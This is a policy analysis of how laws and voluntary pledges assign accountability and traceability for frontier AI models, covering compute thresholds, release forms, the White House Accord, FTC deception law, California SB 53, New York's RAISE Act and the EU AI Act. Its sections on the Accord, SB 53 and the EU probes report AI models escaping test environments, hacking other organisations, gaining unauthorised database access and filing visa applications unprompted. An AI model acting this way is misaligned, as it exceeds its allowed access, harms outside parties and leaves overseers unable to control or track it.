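# Binding accountability and traceability rules for the release of frontier AI models: design options and precedents

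## Frontier models, forms of release and the parties involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies train these models by running an enormous computation over text, images and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

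Other companies usually stand between a frontier model's developer, the company that trains it, and the people the model affects. Cloud companies rent the model out, software firms build products on it, and other firms retrain it for special purposes. After an accident, each may know part of what happened, but perhaps none has a duty to disclose it. Binding accountability and traceability rules try to settle in advance who has to answer and what records must exist. Any such rule must first define which models and parties it covers.

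### How laws mark off a frontier model

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they wanted come before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute. As a first filter, they suggested looking at models whose training takes a very large amount of computation, and legislators have mostly done this.

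Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The total for a training run grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 operations, typical for a model with one billion weights, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A stricter tier, for models with "systemic risk", begins at 10^25. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text as it stood on 27 July 2026, keeps that figure. A model above this threshold is only presumed to belong in the tier. Its developer may argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, but not that good safeguards make it harmless.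 The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in the tier.

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new frontier model. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Legislators in New York and Illinois chose the same compute threshold, as did the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal discussion draft. That draft also proposed a $50 million revenue floor for the basic category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's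 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Revenue tests spare universities and start-ups most of the paperwork, but they can also place different duties on two organisations with equally dangerous models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cautioned against generic company-size thresholds because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build very influential models.

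Computation is only a proxy for capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding and search but very likely took less computation to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after the first long pass over the data, where new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the earlier computation.

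In a mid-2025 list, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, that model would also fall below California's threshold, which was set a month after its release. But nobody outside OpenAI can be sure. Estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put GPT-4.5 above the Californian threshold. Epoch's list included 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out.

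The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it samples many answers or reasons at length first. A fixed threshold also stops distinguishing frontier models once many models exceed it. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range of 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

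Legislators keep training computation as a measure mainly because developers can calculate it before training starts and so know which duties will apply. Test results are available only after training, and evidence about effects on the public comes later still. Bommasani and colleagues therefore accept computation as an easy first filter but reject it as the sole criterion. Companies' own safety policies mostly rely on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies.

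Both kinds of threshold specify what a developer must do as its models become more capable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that they do little to determine who downstream may obtain the capability. That depends on how the developer releases the model.

### Five forms of release

Developers make models available in five main ways, each of which gives up more control than the one before.

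| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything | The whole model |
| Access for selected partners | Who the partners are and, if the contract allows, their queries | The model, its safeguards and the guest list | Access, partner by partner |
| Public app or API (a programming interface) | Accounts, prompts and outputs, within its privacy terms | The model and its filters, for everyone at once | Single accounts or the whole service |
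| Another company's cloud | Whatever the host passes on | New versions, through the host | Access, on the terms of its contract with the host |
| Downloadable weights | Download counts at most | Future versions only | Nothing that anyone has already downloaded |

Regulators have reasons to care about internal use of a model even without an external release, because a model that writes a company's code or screens its customers affects outsiders who never use it. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market once its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others or that affect people's rights. Large developers in California must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

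A developer can give selected partners a login, which keeps the model on the developer's computers, or a copy of the weights, which makes the developer dependent on the partners' security. California's definition of "deploy" excludes access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model, so outside testing does not by itself trigger the public report.

A developer that offers a model through a public API can observe its direct customers closely but knows little about the people who use those customers' products. If a software firm sends the requests of 50,000 users through one account, the developer sees one customer. It can cut that customer off within minutes, but it cannot take back answers already delivered and usually does not learn how they were used. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer supplies the data and the weights stay with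 the developer, which can still inspect the altered model and switch it off.

When another company hosts the model on its cloud, the host holds the billing records and usage logs. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers ask hosts for figures on downloads and queries, since developers may not have them. In the 2024 edition of an index that grades developers on openness, developers scored lowest on information about downstream impact, averaging 15%. The developer has even less information and control when it copies the model onto a customer's own servers. It knows who the customer is and has a contract, but it sees only what the customer reports and needs the customer's help to install a fix or delete the model.

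Publishing a model's weights differs from other forms of release because it is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall released weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than in a closed model. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. Licence terms still apply after the download, though they restrain only those whom the developer can find and sue. Open weights also benefit research, competition and privacy, so few people propose banning them outright. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing open weights in tiers and withholding any model that cannot be released safely.

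By November 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). This small gap makes the question more important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation among its priorities.

### One model along the chain

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a model's weights. A specialist firm downloads them, trains the model further on building-maintenance records and has a cloud company run the modified model. A software company uses this model to build a repair-desk assistant, which it sells to property managers. One evening, a tenant reports a strange smell in the stairwell. The assistant files the message as routine, and the next morning a gas explosion injures a neighbour who has never heard of the product.

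The developer knows how it trained the original model, what the test results were and which safeguards it added. It does not know that its model is being used to process messages about gas. After publication, the only part of this chain it controls is what it says about the model, for instance in a warning or a new version.

The specialist firm is the modifier. It knows its own data and methods but usually knows much less about the model it started from. The extra training may have weakened a safeguard, which the firm will discover only if it tests the safeguards. The firm decides whether to run those tests and what to tell its customers about the changes.

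The cloud company, or host, knows which account ran which model and when, and can stop the service, but it may not know what the model is used for. The software company knows the model's purpose. It wrote the assistant's instructions, chose which messages go to a human, and probably keeps the most useful logs. It was also the party best placed to add a rule that any mention of a smell triggers a phone call. The property manager, as the user, knows the building, saw the result on a screen, and could have read the message, but may not know which model the product contains or that the software company switched models last month.

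The neighbour knows the date and the injury. Everything else that a claim would need is in somebody else's files.

EU law labels several of these parties differently. The European Commission regards the developer as the provider of the model, and a repository does not become the provider merely by hosting the file. The software company may be the provider of the finished system. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes are substantial. One company can also have several roles. Google, for example, trains models, hosts them and builds applications on them.

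Ansari separates the roles of developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner partly because each can cheat in its own way. A deployer can misstate which model it is running. A user can spread suspicious queries over many accounts, and a fine-tuner can retrain a published model to drop its refusals. A scheme that relies on one party's records fails if that party is dishonest.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and transparency

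People use these words almost interchangeably in debates about AI, but the gas case shows how much their meanings can differ. Responsibility means having a task. An engineer at the software company had to check that the assistant passes on emergencies. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome by explaining it, proving compliance with the rules and bearing the consequences. That would normally fall to the company, whatever the engineer did. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can fall on someone who had no part in the task, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Transparency means publishing information, which does not by itself oblige a company to answer to the neighbour or pay them.

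The California Assembly's analysis of the state's frontier AI bill presented transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability. Under the resulting statute, developers answer to the state and can face civil penalties. But *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, observes that the law does not make them liable for downstream harm. Someone harmed by a model therefore gains no new claim for damages from the developer's safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour more transparency, accept that it does not by itself guarantee accountability or redress.

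The EU labels are limited in a similar way, because the Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider apply only to the AI Act and leave open who pays under liability law. Before any party can be held accountable or liable, someone must establish what happened. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which model was involved, who had access to it and what it did.

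## What makes a duty binding

A company may keep traceability records because it finds them useful, because it promised to, or because a law requires it. The difference isn't always sharp, since some promises have legal force and some laws demand very little. A duty is fully binding when it has five parts: a named duty-holder, a definite act, someone entitled to demand the act, evidence that would show a breach, and a sanction.

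Suppose a statute required the software company in the gas case to keep its assistant's logs for two years and give them to a safety regulator on request, with a fine for failing to do so. That duty has all five parts. If the statute addressed only "the AI industry", the software company could point to the cloud host, and the host could point to the developer. If it required "appropriate" logs, the company could claim that whatever logs it had kept were appropriate. Without the regulator, nobody could insist on seeing the logs except through a lawsuit. Without inspections or a second copy of the records, nobody would notice if the company deleted an awkward entry. Without the fine, the company could refuse to comply.

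### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

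The accord has four layers. First, each company commits to internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls also keep the models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

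Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as a commentary in the National Law Review points out. It also doesn't define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the results. The duty-holders are clear, but the other four parts of a binding duty are weak or missing.

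The administration has since made some of the acts more definite. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also to announce a process for introducing the controls by that date and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committee's review of compliance is also due by 31 January, but the companies only "will aim" to meet that date.

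In January, a journalist will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and, if so, whom. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is competent, or independent of the company that pays it. A company that refuses to answer or misses a deadline faces no stated consequence.

Ten days after the signing, the administration described another duty in much stronger words. Anthropic had reported that one of its models under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body whose creation Trump had announced on 4 October, responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the statement did not make clear how the government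 would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The statement also cited no statute. A federal body generally needs authority from Congress to impose a duty on a private company, and it can't create that authority in a press statement.

Companies may obey the accord anyway, because the government buys their products and can make trouble for them in other ways. The accord does not limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the accord, objects that this gives the executive wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. A statute that fixes the penalty limits that discretion, which protects companies as well as the public.

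### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

Existing law may already provide the missing sanction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company publicly promises an outside audit and then skips it without saying so, the FTC could treat the promise as deception. Cato sees this argument as a way to make voluntary commitments partly enforceable.

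The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* had already applied the argument to an earlier set of pledges, the eight principles that executives of seven AI companies endorsed at the White House in July 2023. It added that the states have virtually identical powers.

The FTC's legal test for deception dates from a 1983 policy statement. To be deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and the point must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. According to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*, the FTC's power also covers half-truths, implied claims, and cases where only a significant minority of consumers are misled.

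Much of the accord is too vague for the FTC to enforce. The FTC could prove that a company never hired an auditor, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word nobody has defined. Kelley Drye conceded that many of the 2023 principles were vague or concerned future actions. It considered only some immediately enforceable, such as the promise to test models internally and externally. The accord's new dates also come from a White House statement about what the companies agreed to, and the FTC would have a stronger case if it could cite a company's own announcement.

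Materiality is also uncertain. A hospital choosing a model for patient records may well ask about audits, but someone using a chatbot for recipes has probably never heard of the accord.

The companies could also invoke free speech. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC has long policed commercial speech, which only proposes a transaction and has less constitutional protection than other speech. The think tank was objecting to a different FTC plan, about companies that secretly steer their models' answers, but a signatory could similarly argue that a pledge made beside the president is not commercial speech. This defence is weaker if the company repeats the pledge on its sales pages.

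Even a clear FTC win in a deception case might achieve little. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and the company faces civil penalties only if it breaks the order. A company could also announce that it is leaving the accord, after which it would no longer be misleading anyone about its plans.

The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and its choices change with the administration. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, whose AI tool could produce thousands of realistic fake customer reviews, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agency is now bringing fewer cases about what AI products can do but still acting against false claims about them. It might therefore still act against a company that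 lies about an audit.

The FTC is now investigating the main signatories. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October 2026 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The investigation is not an attempt to enforce the accord, because it had reportedly been under way for months when the FTC confirmed it, one day after the signing. At that point the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

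On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their suit is a more ordinary use of consumer law, because the alleged falsehoods concern the product itself and reached its users. The FTC argument works against the accord's signatories only for promises that are specific, matter to customers and are false when the company makes or repeats them. Under that argument, the FTC can stop a company from lying about its safety measures but can't require it to have any.

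### The test applied to statutes

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that include more of the five parts. The table compares three of these laws with the two White House instruments.

| Instrument | Duty-holder | Main acts | Who can demand them | Evidence of a breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Nobody named | What the company chooses to disclose | None stated; perhaps an FTC case |
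| Super Intelligence Force statement, October 2026 | All AI companies | Disclose incidents at once and repair the harm | The Force, which cited no statute | Company disclosures; complaints from victims | None stated |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on models and incidents | State attorney general | Published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
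| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols; report incidents | State attorney general | Published documents, incident reports, a state oversight office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model; for the top tier, also assess and reduce systemic risk | European Commission | Documents on demand, the Commission's own tests, complaints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

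### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover specified subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability has become dangerous, protects its weights from theft and uses outside assessors. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

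These duties concern only catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The California Assembly's analysis lists several exclusions, including harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The gas explosion, which injured one neighbour, is far below the threshold.

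SB 53 is also narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-weight models. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, legislators also removed a provision letting the attorney general write detailed rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature, so a duty that proves too vague will stay vague until legislators change the law.

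During SB 53's first year, frontier models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, cites these events as evidence that risks once considered hypothetical have become real. It presents the law as useful mainly for collecting evidence for later policy. But by November 2026, basic questions about applying the law remained open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

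The report also urges California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The statute makes this difficult because most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident may not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian pattern, with higher fines for repeat violations and a new office in the state's financial regulator to assess developers and publish annual reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is still untested. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. These audits would fill the largest gap in California's scheme, the lack of independent evidence, if the auditors get enough access and don't depend too heavily on the companies they examine.

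### The EU AI Act

The European law directly requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, inform firms that build on a model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out these duties and adds that an open licence does not exempt models with systemic risk from the documentation requirements.

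The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act describes the duties only in general terms, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice that specifies them in more detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary, and any fine is for breaking the Act rather than the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that hasn't signed must show this in another way.

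The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A missing summary is about the easiest breach to prove, since anyone can check whether it has been published.

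The AI Office's first requests to model developers were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that they were less simple than they sounded. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

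The AI Office can also get evidence from firms that build on a model, which may file formal complaints against its developer, and from whistleblowers, for whom it has opened a reporting channel. A later amendment, Article 75a, allows the Office to inspect premises and interview people. According to Mondaq, these powers apply to finished AI systems under the Office's sole supervision, such as an app that a developer builds on its own model.

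The first major test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins by AI models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and sent further questions on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies.

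It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, and some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads it differently, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the break-ins could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the law has a named duty-holder, an active regulator and a large fine, but no duty that covers what happened.

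The Commission also has trouble establishing the facts. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies had filed incident reports but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) are doing. A duty to report incidents is of little use when the company hasn't noticed them.

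### When the company writes its own rule

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but leaves the most important standard, how much risk is too much, to the developer.

Suppose two developers each release a powerful model without outside testing. The first had written in its framework that it would never release such a model until an outside laboratory had tried to defeat its safeguards, while the second had written that it would consider outside testing where appropriate. Only the first has broken the law under SB 53, even if the models and the risks are identical. A careful lawyer would advise the first company to write a vaguer framework next time. SB 53 allows this, as long as the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days and the new text still covers the required subjects.

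*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep even their own commitments. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

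The best argument for the design is that detailed rules age quickly. A list of required tests written in 2024 might have missed agents that break out of their test environments, and the compute thresholds in these laws are already a poor guide to capability. As Ziosi and colleagues argue, acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Companies hold much of the expertise, so under the law they design the precautions and disclose the evidence, and officials have some means to check their claims. The National Law Review commentary similarly suggests that the accord's requirement for effective controls and independent tests may last longer than a technical specification.

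Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify" in their report to Newsom. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Publishing the frameworks still has some value, because employees, customers and rival companies can compare them, and a company with an unusually weak one may have to explain why. But reputational pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those are probably not the companies that most need a rule.

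The European system also relies on company plans, since signatories to the Code's safety chapter write their own frameworks and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But the Act separately requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can object that a plan is inadequate even if the company followed it perfectly. California's attorney general can ask whether the framework covers the required subjects, whether the company followed it and whether the company's public statements were true, but has no general power to reject a framework as too weak.

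The Commission may find this power difficult to use. To show that a plan is inadequate, it needs some idea of what an adequate plan would contain, and companies often know more about their models than officials do. The AI Office can test models itself and consult a panel of 60 scientific experts. However, it has not yet fined a developer for weak risk management, and a company could challenge such a decision in court.

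Illinois's audits could help the United States rely less on trusting companies and more on verifying what they do. But if auditors compare a company only with its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass. To prevent this, a law would need to set minimum standards or let someone outside the company reject its framework, as some of the bills now before Congress would.

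## Who can be held accountable for a released model

After the gas explosion, an official trying to find out who was responsible could call five companies, and each could truthfully point to something another had done. A law can shorten the search by specifying in advance who is accountable. It can hold the developer responsible for everything, assign responsibility to whoever controls the risk or whoever puts the product on the market, or let the companies divide the duties by contract. Existing laws combine these approaches.

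### The developer answers for everything

The case for holding the developer accountable starts from three premises. The developer made the choices that determine what the model can do, a fault in the model reaches every product built on it, and there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to watch them all. All three are largely true. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of a facial recognition service that works poorly for some demographic groups. Every application that relies on the service inherits the bias, and the firms that built them may be unable to tell where it came from. It takes less work for the developer to fix the fault once than for each of those firms to work around it.

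But the conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that the developer could have prevented the harm, which is often false. The developer in the gas case did not know that anyone was using its model to sort messages about gas. If it were accountable for every use of a model that anyone can download, it could not estimate or limit the risk, and its safest course would be to stop publishing weights. The software company would also have less reason to add a rule about strange smells.

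### Whoever controls the risk answers

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This seems fair, because nobody is held responsible for harm they could not have prevented, and it gives everyone who can reduce a risk a reason to do so. In the gas case, the software company would bear most of the responsibility, and the specialist firm would bear a share if its training had weakened a safeguard.

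Applying the rule requires finding out who had control. This is difficult because when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any of them responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that her version of the problem begins inside a single firm, where nobody is responsible for all the development decisions.

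Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI has made the problem worse by spreading the work over a chain of firms that may not know of one another. A firm can usually identify its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs in turn, but few firms beyond that. They call this limit the accountability horizon. As in the gas case, often nobody knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risk. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between these organisations.

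Sometimes no controlling party exists. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital with AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first system's vendor releases a routine update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second vendor has not changed the alarm system, but it now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse. The hospital connected the two systems, but it may not have known that the update mattered.

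### Whoever puts the product on the market answers

EU law mostly holds the provider accountable, meaning the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An official can usually identify the provider before anything goes wrong, whereas an inquiry into who controlled the model normally starts after the harm.

Accountability can also pass to companies further down the supply chain. Under *Article 25* of the EU's AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one for hiring or law enforcement, if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, even though it has not changed the model. It is less clear whether the same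 applies if the company's recruiters only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs. The high-risk duties will not apply until late 2027 or 2028, and a repair desk for tenants would probably fall outside them anyway.

The market rule depends on the seller being able to get what it needs from its suppliers. Cobbe and colleagues doubted that it could when they examined a draft of the Act. Under the draft, a customer that changed a system's purpose would have had to vouch for training and testing it had never seen, while the company that trained the system faced no obligations. They warned that some customers would pretend to comply.

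The amendments of July 2026 partly meet the objection. The original provider still no longer counts as the provider, but it must give its successor technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Careful lawyers will put that statement into every standard contract, and a customer who ignores it will be in the position that Cobbe and colleagues described.

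### The companies divide the duties by contract

Companies know their supply chain better than a legislator does. They can agree by contract who tests the model, who keeps the logs and who pays for a recall, and they can change the terms when the technology changes. The AI Act also relies on contracts, requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how an open-weight developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

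Even when the parties do sign a contract, they rarely bargain as equals, because a large AI company can do without any one customer, while the customer may depend on the model for its whole product. Cobbe and colleagues describe the resulting standard terms, which let the AI company change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens through its use. In data protection law, such companies often describe themselves as mere processors acting on a customer's instructions. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh such labels, but courts can apply that principle only if someone brings a case.

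A contract between companies can settle which of them reimburses another, but it can't settle whether any of them owes an explanation to a regulator or to an injured person who never signed it.

The market rule is the best starting point for a regulator because it identifies the responsible party without an investigation. The control rule is also needed to make suppliers disclose information that only they have, and contracts can then distribute the costs. A review in Jotwell notes that the many-hands problem has also led some lawyers to favour strict or enterprise liability, but that concerns who pays damages.

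### When a modifier becomes the accountable party

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

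For large language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 250 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations,

and the line for a modifier is a third of that, 10^25. Suppose the specialist firm in the gas case trains this model on 100 million tokens of maintenance records, roughly as much text as several hundred long books. That takes 1.5 × 10^20 operations, about one part in 67,000 of what it would need to cross the line. To cross it, the firm would need 6.7 trillion tokens.

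Those 100 million tokens could instead be examples of the model answering dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Training would take the same amount of computation, but the model could become far more dangerous.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. The Commission concedes that few modifications may cross the threshold today and says it set the rule with future modifications in mind. A modifier that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

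If a modifier doesn't know how much computation went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. Oddly, a firm that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the example does not become a provider if the developer has published its figure, but does if the developer has kept the figure secret and left no way to estimate it.

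The guidelines treat the one-third threshold as only an indicative criterion, so the European Commission could still count a fine-tune that uses little computation but removes a model's safeguards as a significant change. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. A firm that relied on that answer would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission later took the broader view. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

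Below the compute threshold, it isn't clear who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. Yet the Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider anything. Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier's successive changes add up. If three different firms modified a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original computation, the result could be a very different model even though none of them crossed the threshold.

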